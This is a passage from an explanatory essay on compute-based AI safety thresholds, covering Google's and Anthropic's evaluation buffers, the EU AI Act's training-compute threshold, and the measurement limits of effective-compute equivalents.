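A late test can still come after a model has passed a dangerous level. Google planned to design its tests to give a warning while a model was at least a sixfold rise in effective compute away from that level, but the tests were also a sixfold rise apart. A model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round could therefore reach the dangerous level just as the next round came due. If Google measured a sixfold rise when the true rise was eightfold, the model could pass that level before anyone tested it again.

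Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, which proved hard to put into practice. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its techniques at the time couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

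Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several attempts. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that chain of thought improved performance on some mathematics problems as much as training with about nine times the compute. If the gain on dangerous tasks were similar, leaving out chain of thought would use up the whole buffer. Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team explained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that this did not matter.

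### What replaced the multiples

Both companies have since moved towards judging changes in capability more directly. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not use a compute multiple to decide when to assess a model. Google carries out a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. It carries out another for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

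To look for such changes, Google examines post-trained versions of the model. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its results on general capability benchmarks. Google still keeps the safety buffer, and may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic describes these as quantifying risk across all the models it has deployed. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary. The policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026.

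These rules can cover improvements from post-training or tools that a count of pretraining compute would miss. They also leave more to the developer's judgement. People who agree on how to measure effective compute can work out whether it has risen sixfold, but they may still disagree about whether an improvement is "material" or "significant".

### Raw compute in law

Legislators have mostly counted training compute directly. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and has additional duties, such as assessing systemic risks. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can designate other models on different grounds.

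The main advantage of raw compute is that developers can count it. They also know roughly how much they will use before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips and choose the model's size and the amount of training text. The law can therefore impose duties before a potentially dangerous model exists. A capability score is available only after training, and a developer could lower it by testing the model badly.

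But the compute total depends on which operations are counted. In the earlier example of a student model trained on another model's text, including all of the teacher's training raised the compute about 13-fold. A legal definition therefore has to specify which operations count. Regulators also depend on developers for the figures, since outsiders can often only estimate the training compute of closed models.

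The argument for using equivalents is that they are closer than raw training compute to what the law is meant to control. In the table compiled by Ruan and colleagues, Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a sixth of Falcon-180B's compute. Yi scored nearly 7 points higher on MMLU, though Falcon did slightly better on commonsense tests. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Falcon but not Yi.

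A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as training recipes improve. If recipes become six times as efficient each year, which Ho and colleagues consider plausible, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. A model with that ability could be far below the threshold. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it will then cover more models that are far from the frontier.

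Safety thresholds based on equivalents would have their own problems. A regulator would have to specify the tests, the way of combining them, the prompts and the reasoning budget, and then replace the tests when they became too easy. Developers would have a reason to dispute each choice. General ability is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is in a particular field such as cyberattacks.

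Raw compute is a better first filter than equivalent compute because it can be used before training and is relatively easy to audit. It is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a finished model needs, and direct tests of the relevant capabilities are better for that than raw or equivalent compute. Equivalent compute could help between these two steps by identifying models below the raw compute threshold that perform like models above it.

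### Why multiples work better within one developer's recipe

If a regulator did use equivalents, it could set a threshold as a fixed level or as a multiple. A fixed level, such as 10²⁵ Llama-2-equivalent FLOP on a given set of tests, corresponds to one capability score, so the regulator could restate it in Qwen1.5 FLOP and cover exactly the same models. With a multiple, the choice of reference family affects how much a model has to improve before the rule applies. A sixfold rise in equivalent compute requires the score to increase by w_f log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78 w_f, where w_f is the reference family's slope per tenfold increase in compute.

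On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a sixfold rise in equivalent compute is a gain of 0.36 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 0.21 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so testing after each sixfold rise would mean new tests about every eight months with LLaMA 2 as the reference family and about every five months with LLaMA 3.1.

A developer comparing its new model with its previous one avoids much of this problem. It knows the training compute of both and can test them in the same way, including by measuring their loss on the same private text. It can also train small models with the old and new recipes to measure the gain in efficiency, and use that gain to estimate the new model's effective compute before the main run starts.

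The distances in compute are also shorter, so unequal slopes matter less. If the new recipe's slope is 10% steeper, the compute multiplier changes by about 12% over a threefold range of compute, compared with nearly 60% over a hundredfold range. In the earlier example of a model above the reference family's range, the equivalent was uncertain by a factor of 2.2 in either direction. With that error, a measured sixfold difference could be anywhere from about 2.7-fold to 13-fold, which is too wide a range to tell whether a fourfold or sixfold trigger has been reached.

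The comparison becomes harder even within one company when the training recipe changes a lot. Reasoning training can raise mathematics scores without much effect on other abilities, so no single multiple of the old recipe's compute describes the improvement. Private data can make a company's internal estimate more precise, but outsiders can't easily check it, and the company may have a commercial reason to prefer a lower figure. A regulator relying on a trigger based on such an estimate would need access to the small-scale experiments as well as the final number.
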